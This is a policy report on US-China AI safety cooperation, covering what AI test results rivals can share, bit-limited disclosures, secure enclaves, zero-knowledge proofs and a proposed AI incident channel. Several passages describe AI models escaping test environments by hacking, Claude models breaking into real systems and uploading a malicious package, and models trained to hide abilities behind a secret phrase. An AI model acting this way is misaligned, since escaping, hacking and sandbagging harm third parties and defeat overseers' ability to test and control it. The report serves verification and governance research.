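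An American commitment can reassure Beijing only if an aggressive American government would expect to lose more than it gained by breaking it. Powerful AI might make that gain enormous, and a damaged reputation would matter less to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a future president may want different things from the one who made the promise.

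Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be very hard to prove if everyone knew the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. But Chinese leaders are unlikely to be certain that such power is possible, that America will get it first, or that America would use it against them. While they still have those doubts, a modest commitment might be enough to stop them from taking extreme risks, though it would not make either country's AI easier to control.

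## What can a state tell a rival about its AI without revealing what it can do?

A state can tell a rival a lot about how it governs AI while revealing little about what its AI can do. Sharing test results is riskier, and the finer details of a test for dangerous abilities can show a rival how to produce those abilities. Engineers have begun to build tools that let two parties obtain a test result without showing each other the model or the questions, but the trials so far have involved organisations on good terms.

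Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish proliferation, where a rival learns how to build more capable AI, from unintended disclosure, where it learns how capable the other country's AI already is. An engineer may cause proliferation by describing a new training method, while an official who mentions that a laboratory has started testing its models for hacking skills may disclose a capability without explaining how the models work.

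### Four areas of joint research

Bucknall and colleagues assessed how far joint work in four areas of technical safety would expose a state to four risks. The work could make everyone's AI more capable, when the state might have preferred to keep the gain for itself. It could help the rival in particular. It could expose other secrets, such as a power grid's weak points, which researchers need to know to estimate the danger from AI-aided hacking. It could also let the rival commit sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

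| Area | Advances everyone's AI | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

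Verification methods were judged suitable for cooperation because they mostly confirm claims a state has already made. Confirming how much computing power went into a training run, for example, does not improve the model. But engineers who design such checks together may need to know a lot about each other's chips, and one side could plant a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

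Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They did best because they record what both sides already know. Their main weakness is political, since governments and companies often try to write standards that favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster that two countries built for safety research could also train a weapons system. Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do, are risky because testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model, and sharing those methods would improve the rival's models. For example, researchers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A precise measure of a dangerous ability also gives a developer a target to train toward.

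These ratings are expert judgements. The paper gives a reason for each one but does not measure leaks from past projects or calculate a score. Evaluations are rated only one step worse than verification methods in three columns and equal in the fourth, so other experts might have put them closer together. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and Chinese experts might consider joint work on chip-based checks much more dangerous, given Beijing's suspicion of backdoors in Nvidia's chips. The paper also compares risks but not benefits, and protocols may be safe partly because a government can agree to one without changing much.

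### When safety methods make AI more capable

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss subjects such as risk management instead, because many safety methods are dual-use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This can make the model more polite or honest, but it can equally instil Communist Party ideology. Tests of a model's hacking skills can also serve as training exercises. Research on what happens inside models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips.

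RAND also worries that if safety measures, or "seatbelts and brakes", made Chinese AI more reliable, China's armed forces might use it in more places, including some where it still wasn't reliable enough. American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons.

RAND partly accepts the objection that China's excellent researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, especially if progress speeds up. That argument has become stronger since January 2025, as AI has taken over more of the work of AI research. But it applies only to secrets, so American officials protect no lead by refusing to discuss a safety method that a laboratory has already published.

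The safer subjects that RAND proposes include risk-management frameworks, thresholds for dangerous behaviour and the experience of running a safety institute. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations at the time required in some form and American officials were still only discussing. RAND hopes that such contacts would also build the relationships needed for closer cooperation later. Ding's finding that complex nuclear devices required long contact between engineers only partly supports this, because officials who compare risk frameworks may never meet the people who build the models.

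### What experts can talk about

Guest and Williams looked for subjects that Chinese and American experts could discuss in Track II talks with little risk of either kind of leak. Their list covers:

- how developers carry out good practices, such as risk assessments before release and outside audits;
- what each country has learned from regulating AI;
- which risks need international agreements, and where to draw red lines;
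- how to stop dangerous AI from spreading to third countries;
- how accidents or misuse could lead to catastrophe, judging from published research;
- safety methods that add little to a model's usefulness;
- how to organise safety tests, and how to test whether a model can evade human control.

The sixth item is an exception to RAND's general warning. Guest and Williams give three examples: keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other, discouraging them from acquiring power, and detecting unusual behaviour. A model that avoids acquiring power may even be less useful for some tasks, so a rival would gain little from knowing how to build one.

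The last item depends on a distinction between offensive abilities, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon, and evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server its developer doesn't control. Guest and Williams think evasive tests are safer to share because a rival would have trouble turning a model's disobedience into a weapon. They admit that some of these tests might help people build better AI agents. The incidents of 2026 have made that problem harder to dismiss. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July by hacking, so testing whether a model can escape also tests whether it can break into other computers.

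Even a harmless-sounding subject can hint at what a state's AI can do. If a company says it has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that its models are close to posing that danger. A laboratory that suddenly tightens security may lead others to suspect that it has built something much more powerful. If one delegation keeps raising AI-aided cyberattacks, the other may suspect that the first has seen alarming results at home. These inferences can be wrong, and a government that overestimates its rival may speed up its own AI development.

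Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find subjects their governments already agree on. Such a subject can still do badly by Guest and Williams's standard. For example, both governments fear AI-aided biological attack, but neither would want to share its tests for that risk. ChinaTalk cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West where these conversations could happen. Brookings (2026) attributes the survival of its own dialogue with Tsinghua to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

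### From safe to sensitive

The table ranks eight disclosures from safest to most sensitive. The order follows from the arguments of Bucknall and colleagues, RAND, and Guest and Williams, none of whom ranked all eight.

| Disclosure | What it reveals | How to limit the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | How a company or government makes decisions; a sudden change may hint at a new ability | Publish updates on a fixed schedule |
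| Security standards | What level of protection a laboratory aims for | Agree on aims and keep the actual defences private |
| Evaluation methods | What testers look for and how carefully they work | Share general methods, such as how to isolate a model, and leave out dangerous subjects |
| Pass-or-fail results | Whether a model is above or below one line | Fix the line and the number of tests in advance |
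| Full scores | How strong a model is, where it is weak and how fast it is improving | Report broad bands |
| Test questions | What the tester knows and fears; material for training a model | Keep them secret and use each set once |
| Elicitation techniques | How to get more out of any model, including the rival's | Use them only where the rival cannot see them |
| Weights | The whole model, ready to run, copy and alter | Test the model without handing it over |

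How sensitive a disclosure is depends on its subject as well as its type. A full score on a test for biased answers is much less sensitive than a single "pass" on a test of weapons knowledge. That's why Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals who want to cooperate on evaluations start with problems such as false or biased content.

Test questions can reveal sensitive information. Someone who reads a question about an unusual way to alter a virus can infer that somebody in the tester's government thinks it might work. Questions also lose their value once a developer has them, because a model can be trained on the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half.

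Weights are at the bottom because anyone who has them has the model. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank the most important tasks in AI security, and the experts ranked deterring theft and sabotage by other states first. China's open-weight models need no such protection, and American testers can run them on their own machines without permission and without revealing their questions. Chinese testers cannot do this with the leading American models, so protections for closed models would matter more to Washington as a developer and to Beijing as a tester.

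### Why distillation has made technical exchange suspect

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without needing access to the stronger model's weights. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

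Three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models in September 2026, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that, when the two governments met in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

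The dispute makes ordinary safety work look suspicious. If a Chinese institute asks to put thousands of questions to an American model, it may want to study the model's safeguards, or a company may want the answers to train its own model. This is a particular problem with the reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Safety researchers like to read this reasoning because it can show why the model did something dangerous, but it is also excellent training material. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from customers since 2024, partly for competitive reasons.

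Even small exchanges can help a rival. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open Chinese model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model, and it became much better at competition mathematics. The Chinese model was already capable, so the examples probably drew out existing skills more than they taught new ones. Still, a few hundred full answers from a test of hacking skills could be useful to a rival.

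The fear of distillation is therefore a good reason to keep transcripts private, but not to withhold every result, because a simple pass or fail contains too little information to train a useful model.

### How much twenty answers can reveal

A pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two possibilities. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest limiting tests to such answers, so that a tester can learn little else. But a tester who can choose each question after seeing the last answer can still accumulate information quickly.

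Suppose a model has scored 68.3 out of 100 on a hacking test, and its government will say only whether the score reaches a threshold the rival chooses. The rival first asks about 50, and each answer lets it halve the range in which the score could lie.

| Question | Threshold | Answer | Where the score must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Pass | 50 to 100 |
| 2 | 75 | Fail | 50 to 75 |
| 3 | 62.5 | Pass | 62.5 to 75 |
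| 4 | 68.75 | Fail | 62.5 to 68.75 |
| After 10 | | | 68.26 to 68.36 |
| After 20 | | | within a range of about 0.0001 |

Each answer halves the range, so the rival can locate the score to within about one millionth (1/2²⁰) of the full scale with 20 answers. In practice, it would need fewer. A test with 200 equally weighted questions has only 201 possible scores, and eight answers can identify any one of them because 2⁸ is 256.

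An agreement therefore has to cap the number of answers. Fixing the thresholds before anyone sees a result also helps. Twenty evenly spaced thresholds divide the scale into only 21 bands, each nearly five points wide. The rival learns far less from these 20 answers than it would if it could choose each threshold after seeing the previous answer.

The cap should also cover repeated tests. One answer in each of 12 subjects, four times a year, makes 48 answers a year. Together they would show which abilities were improving and roughly when, even without giving a precise score in any subject. The two sides should also agree on the list of subjects at the start, because a government that accepted five tests and then refused a sixth would reveal something by refusing.

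The number of bits a state discloses limits how much a rival could learn, but doesn't show how important that information is. The answer to "Can this model help design a biological weapon?" takes only one bit, yet it could reveal a dangerous capability.

### The Open Skies model

The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem in aerial photography. In 1992, the members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact agreed to let one another fly unarmed planes over their territory. They limited ordinary photographs to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which was fine enough to tell a tank from a truck but too coarse to reveal much about the tank's design.

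The country being overflown did not have to trust its visitors to respect the limit. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, it could inspect the plane before take-off to check that it was unarmed and carried only the agreed sensors, or insist that the visitors use one of its own planes. The treaty took effect in 2002 and worked for years, but relations worsened, and the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, each accusing the other side of breaking the rules.

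Governments could limit the detail in AI test results, much as the treaty limited camera resolution. Two governments could agree on a few bands, such as "cannot do the task", "can do it with expert help" and "can do it alone". They would approve the test software together, as the treaty's members certified cameras, and the software would release only the band. That would bring inspection closer to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of revealing compliance and nothing else.

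The comparison is imperfect because the meaning of an AI test changes as models improve, whereas a camera's resolution stays the same from one flight to the next. A band that covered a harmless range of abilities one year might conceal an important difference the next, so the governments would have to keep renegotiating the scale.

### Committing to the model and the questions

Each side also needs to know that the other has not changed the test after seeing how it would turn out. A cryptographic commitment can provide this. It works rather like a sealed envelope:

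1. The tester combines the file of questions with a long random number.
2. Software turns the combination into a short string of characters, which works as a fingerprint. Changing even one letter of one question would produce a different string.
3. The tester publishes the string. It doesn't reveal the questions, and the random number stops anyone from checking guesses against it.
4. After the test, the tester can show the questions and the random number to the rival or to an agreed referee, who repeats the calculation and confirms that the strings match.

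The developer should do the same with its model, and must do so before it learns the questions. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show why in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, where they played a dishonest developer who knew the test data in advance and chose its training data accordingly. One of their models achieved over 99% accuracy on the test but less than 30% on new examples of the same kind. Cryptographic proofs would have correctly certified the 99% figure. They also found that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to this sort of cheating.

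Rivals would therefore need new questions for each test. Old questions could still serve as examples of what the test had covered, as long as the subject was not itself dangerous.

### Testing in a sealed environment

Commitments prevent later changes, but someone still has to put the questions to the model. Usually, either the tester sends them to the developer, who can read them, or the developer gives the tester a copy of the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect testers' secrets especially poorly.

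A secure enclave offers a way out. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, which the chip uses to sign statements about what software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can use one:

1. One party rents a suitable machine. It can switch the machine off but gets no other special powers.
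2. The machine produces a signed fingerprint of its software. Each party checks that it matches software the party has already examined.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the tester uploads the encrypted questions and the code for marking the answers.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. It may black out sensitive parts if the machine can confirm that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
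5. Once both parties approve, the machine runs the test and releases the agreed result.
6. The machine shuts down and destroys the temporary keys.

The review in step 4 matters because a pass-or-fail answer can leak information unrelated to the test. A dishonest tester could write code that returns "pass" if a certain number in the model's weights is even, then do the same for other numbers to learn more about the weights.

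Engineers have shown that the basic procedure works. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried it with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that they used GPT-2, a public model then five years old, in place of Anthropic's own. The test data was also public, just five rows of a biology dataset, so neither party had a secret at stake.

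In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran larger tests, with 500 prompts each, on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their enclave had no graphics processor, which made the tests about 100 times slower and 21.7 times more expensive than on an ordinary graphics processor. They also designed a way for users to check, after the audit, that the model answering their questions is the one that was audited.

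The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. AVERI, a research institute, tested it with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. Trask and colleagues say the main difficulty had shifted from computing power to the time people spent on legal agreements and reviewing code.

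The American government is interested too. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

### Why an enclave may not be safe enough for rivals

The Google test depended on more trust than rivals are likely to have. AVERI accepted that Google couldn't replace all its private software with code AVERI could inspect. The machine ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services helped verify it. An enclave is supposed to remain secure unless the cloud company and the chipmaker work together against a user, but in this test the cloud company also owned the model.

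The chipmaker would also be a problem between the United States and China. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and Beijing would wonder whether Washington could obtain their keys. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier chosen by the parties may be able to take over the power to approve software from the vendor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. If the results agreed, both sides could be more confident in them, but the secrets would be less safe because a single compromised machine could leak them.

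Researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech have already broken the security of such machines. SecurityWeek reports that their attack, TEE.fail, extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using a device placed between the processor and memory. The Google test used Intel's enclave technology. An attacker who has extracted the keys can also undermine Nvidia's protections. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for far less.

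The attack requires physical access, so the machine's location matters. The developer's government could try to read the questions if the machine were in its country, and the tester's government could try to steal the model if the machine were in the tester's country. A neutral building with guards from both sides would reduce the danger, but it would bring back some of the inspection problems that sealed testing was meant to avoid.

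*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar view. It considers the security of basic evaluations nearly solved in theory but doubts that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. Another limit is that the tests so far used models that run on one graphics processor or none, while the largest models need many. The chip mechanisms proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could also run sealed tests and show that a developer had run particular tests at intervals during training, but countries would still have to build these mechanisms.

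### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusted hardware. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For an AI test, the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. It then runs the model on a question and provides the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. The tester can check the proof without seeing the weights.

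Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) can prove a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, a test with 200 answers of that length would take about five hours and cost $13. But Sable doesn't hide the weights completely, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends it for open models.

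Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg reports that it works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only the single token that follows a passage of text. FlashProve protects the weights for a limited number of proofs, at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit by disguising the weights anew in every proof.

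These systems prove the behaviour of a version of a model specially prepared to use only whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's version of one Qwen model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two other Qwen models, the prepared versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. That is close enough for many purposes, but two governments would have to agree that it suits theirs.

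The proofs also protect only the developer's secrets. The tester never sees the weights, but the developer has to see the tester's questions to run the model on them. An enclave can protect both the weights and the questions, if the hardware is secure. Rivals could use proofs for questions they were willing to reveal, such as those testing whether a model refuses to write biased or fraudulent material, and use enclaves for the rest.

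### The right model, doing its best

None of these methods can show that a government has submitted its most capable model. A commitment proves that the model didn't change, and a zero-knowledge proof shows what outputs that model produced, but a laboratory may have a more capable one that it hasn't disclosed. Finding it would require other checks, such as those on chips and data centres that a joint slowdown would need.

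A developer could also train a model to fail questions about weapons unless the user supplied a secret phrase. An enclave would accurately report the failure, even though the model could answer the questions. Testers can try to draw out hidden abilities, and in an enclave they could do so without showing the developer their techniques, but they could never be sure that they had succeeded.

A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is weak evidence that a rival lacks it, because a low score can be faked. A high score is much harder to fake if the questions are new and secret. Good behaviour is also harder to fake on unfamiliar tests. If a model refuses hundreds of unfamiliar requests for help with a biological weapon, its safeguards probably work, unless it has recognised the test. Washington and Beijing could start by testing the safeguards of models their companies have already released,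 because each government would want its own companies to pass.

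## Is a US-China channel for AI incidents likely to work?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither has said publicly who will staff it or what counts as an incident. The channel could work if officials use it regularly for minor matters. If they save it for emergencies, as the two governments have mostly done with their existing hotlines, it will probably fail when they need it.

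### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus. China's August 2024 account of a meeting between Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round did not take place before Biden left office. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (April 2025) called the results of the Geneva talks modest.

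After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) had reported that the September talks would be the first of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. But Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of trade consultations. Combining the two may matter later, because officials who negotiate AI alongside tariffs can more easily trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

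During preparations for Xi's visit to Washington, the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of significant AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Xi visited later that week, and on 26 September both governments announced an AI incident channel and a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

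It isn't clear whether the November round took place. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced a round between officials. Ng reports that the meeting lasted about an hour. It also had to cover trade and Taiwan.

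The public accounts of Shenzhen don't suggest that the leaders settled how the channel would work. The Chinese account, published by Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication on safety risks but doesn't mention the channel. According to AsiaOne, Bessent discussed the understanding on military decisions and the competition over chips in a television interview the next day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but neither of the other accounts supports it. On 23 November, the Brookings Institution held a public discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

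Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda is mostly trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and a truce that expires on 10 January. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The plan could include rules for the channel, but the Chinese account does not say whether the plan will cover AI.

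### What the governments have left open

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* points out that public statements do not explain who would answer an alert, which incidents would qualify or what should happen next. Bessent has promised swift notification but given no deadline.

The two governments' descriptions also differ in scope. Bessent says each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers to "AI-related incidents", which could include attacks that use someone else's model. The difference would have mattered after the attacks on French supermarkets, which Bessent blamed on a Chinese model. Beijing denied that Chinese AI was involved, yet under Bessent's description it would have had to report the attacks, whereas Xinhua's broader wording could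 have let Washington raise the case itself.

Staffing the channel may be harder than it sounds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American government bodies that could contribute, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency. None of them is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on releases or negotiating with a rival about risk. Responsibility in China is also spread across several bodies, including its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army.

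The most detailed public proposal is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It suggests that the State Department run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models. The State Department already runs a centre that exchanges messages about nuclear weapons, and CAISI has agreements with the leading American AI companies. For the Chinese end, it suggests the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

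These pairings make sense, but every extra office adds time. An American warning might go from a company to CAISI, then to the State Department, the Chinese foreign ministry, the Chinese regulator and finally the organisation at risk. If each of the five transfers took three hours, the warning would take 15 hours to arrive. Technical staff on both sides should therefore be able to talk directly and tell the diplomats afterwards.

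Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The cause could be a malfunction, misuse, unexpected behaviour or a compromised system. Notices would be voluntary and contain technical facts. The channel would exclude attacks that are clearly the work of a state.

The last rule would keep arguments about spying out of the channel. But a message would be most useful in the first hours of an intrusion, when the victim often can't tell whether a government is responsible. A better rule would let either side ask about an unexplained event without accusing anyone.

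### The agendas on offer

Bessent has named three subjects for the wider dialogue: incident alerts, best practices for testing models before release, and keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary mentions only the risks and benefits of AI. According to a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre, the United States has shaped many of the proposed agenda items.

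Outside experts would put more emphasis on the work that makes alerts intelligible. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also published by IAPS, propose a standing body with four jobs:

- agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- exchange routine information about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- write procedures for notifying each other;
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

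Officials have publicly committed to notification but have said little about definitions or reviews. Christopher LaRoche thinks one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack because the two lack shared criteria, according to EconoTimes' summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, also favours regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking". Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Bessent's proposal on testing practices fits Chan's approach as long as the two sides discuss how to run tests and don't share the scores.

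An Oxford Martin School study of American and Chinese documents, by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, gives some reason to think the two governments could agree on definitions of AI incidents. It found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. A model that leaves a test environment and enters somebody else's network is a failure of reliability, so both governments already have language for it. But the study compared documents that governments and companies wrote for their own purposes, and a shared worry about unreliable systems doesn't mean that either side wants to report its own failures.

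### What happened to earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by commercial telegram. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping the Western Union messenger wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). In 1963, a hotline replaced the messenger with a direct text link, and operators exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature.

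One message from the 1967 Arab–Israeli war closely resembles an AI incident notice. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, on 8 June, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet officers could see planes leaving a carrier in the middle of a war but could not tell why. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to investigate. In 1971 the two governments agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents and some missile launches. They used the hotline dozens of times in all, according to War on the Rocks.

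The United States and the Soviet Union added a channel for routine business in 1988, when they opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to exchange notices about missile launches, inspections and the movement of weapons. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Russia stopped sending those in 2023 but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. Launch notices protect both countries because an unexpected launch could look like the start of a war.

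#### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 for nearly three days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring a state to give notice "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The notice should include the time, place, likely cause and size of the release, and the sender can mark information as confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, runs regular exercises to test the system.

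The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a good model for the format of an AI notice, but it has not ensured that countries report accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident there was responsible, but European governments could still measure the ruthenium and use wind data to estimate its source. The victim of an AI intrusion, by contrast, may not notice it, or may trace it only as far as a rented server in a third country.

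#### Lines between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments announced a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and added a defence telephone link in 2008. Both have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The defence link went unused during the disputes over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and a Chinese balloon over the United States in 2023. Calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice.

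The US-China defence link appears to have worked at least once. In autumn 2020, Chinese commanders feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Ruhl warns that such cases are hard to judge, because most crisis messages are classified and nobody can know what would have happened without them.

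In the failed cases, China showed its anger at the United States by refusing to talk. In 2020, it was afraid and wanted information. An AI incident could produce either reaction. If a runaway American model damaged a Chinese hospital network, technical staff would want to know how to stop it, but political leaders might refuse the call in protest.

Elmgren and Koh propose putting the channel in civilian agencies to reduce the danger that a dispute will interrupt it. That should help, because the Chinese military's contacts are often the first to be cut. Godek and Elmgren would model their dialogue on the US-China maritime safety talks, which have a narrow scope and regular meetings. Regular meetings make a channel sturdier, but politics can still disrupt it, as when Beijing cancelled a meeting of that forum after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

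### Why a line kept for emergencies tends to fail

A channel might fail simply because officials change jobs, telephone numbers stop working, or interpreters don't know the technical terms. If a third of the named contacts left each year and nobody updated the list, about 30% of it would still be correct after three years (0.667³ ≈ 0.30).

Officials also become reluctant to use a channel that has never been used for minor incidents. If every earlier message has been about a catastrophe, the next one will cause alarm before anyone reads it, so the sender may wait until the facts are certain, which could take days. Senior leaders will probably want to approve the message, and their counterparts will want to approve the reply.

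An official who sends a short report through the channel every month can send an extra one without implying that a disaster has happened. Through regular exchanges, both sides also learn what an ordinary message looks like, how quickly the other replies and which questions it refuses to answer.

The reporting threshold determines how much practice the two governments get using the channel. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. If five American companies each had 20 cases a year and Washington reported them all, Beijing would receive about two notices a week, many of them trivial. Under the definition that Elmgren and Koh propose, which requires an urgent large-scale response, Beijing might receive none for years. They recognise this problem and also recommend regular non-emergency exchanges. A sensible middle threshold would be any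 case in which an AI system enters a computer system in the other country without permission, or could easily harm one.

### A notice about Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that show what a notice might contain. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models and had told them they were in a simulation. But a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of code that programmers use in their own software. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

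None of these four cases seems to have needed an urgent large-scale response, so all of them would probably fall below the emergency threshold. The package would meet the lower threshold, because programmers in China could have downloaded it. A Chinese security team that found it might also have suspected an attack, since Beijing has said it is worried about Claude Mythos.

The table drafts a notice for that case. The third column shows what Beijing could learn from each field about the model's abilities.

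| Field | What the notice could say | What it reveals about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the package went up, and when staff discovered it | Little, though a full timeline would show how fast the model works |
| Systems affected | The repository, the package's name and any known downloads | Little, unless the notice lists every target the model tried |
| Whether contained | Whether the test has stopped and the package is gone | Almost nothing |
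| Contact | A technical duty officer who can answer questions | Nothing |
| Model | "An AI model undergoing a cybersecurity test", or its name | A lot if the model is unreleased, because the name links it to a proven skill |
| Method | "A malicious package", or the exact steps the model took | The most, because the steps show how skilled the model is and may help others repeat the attack |

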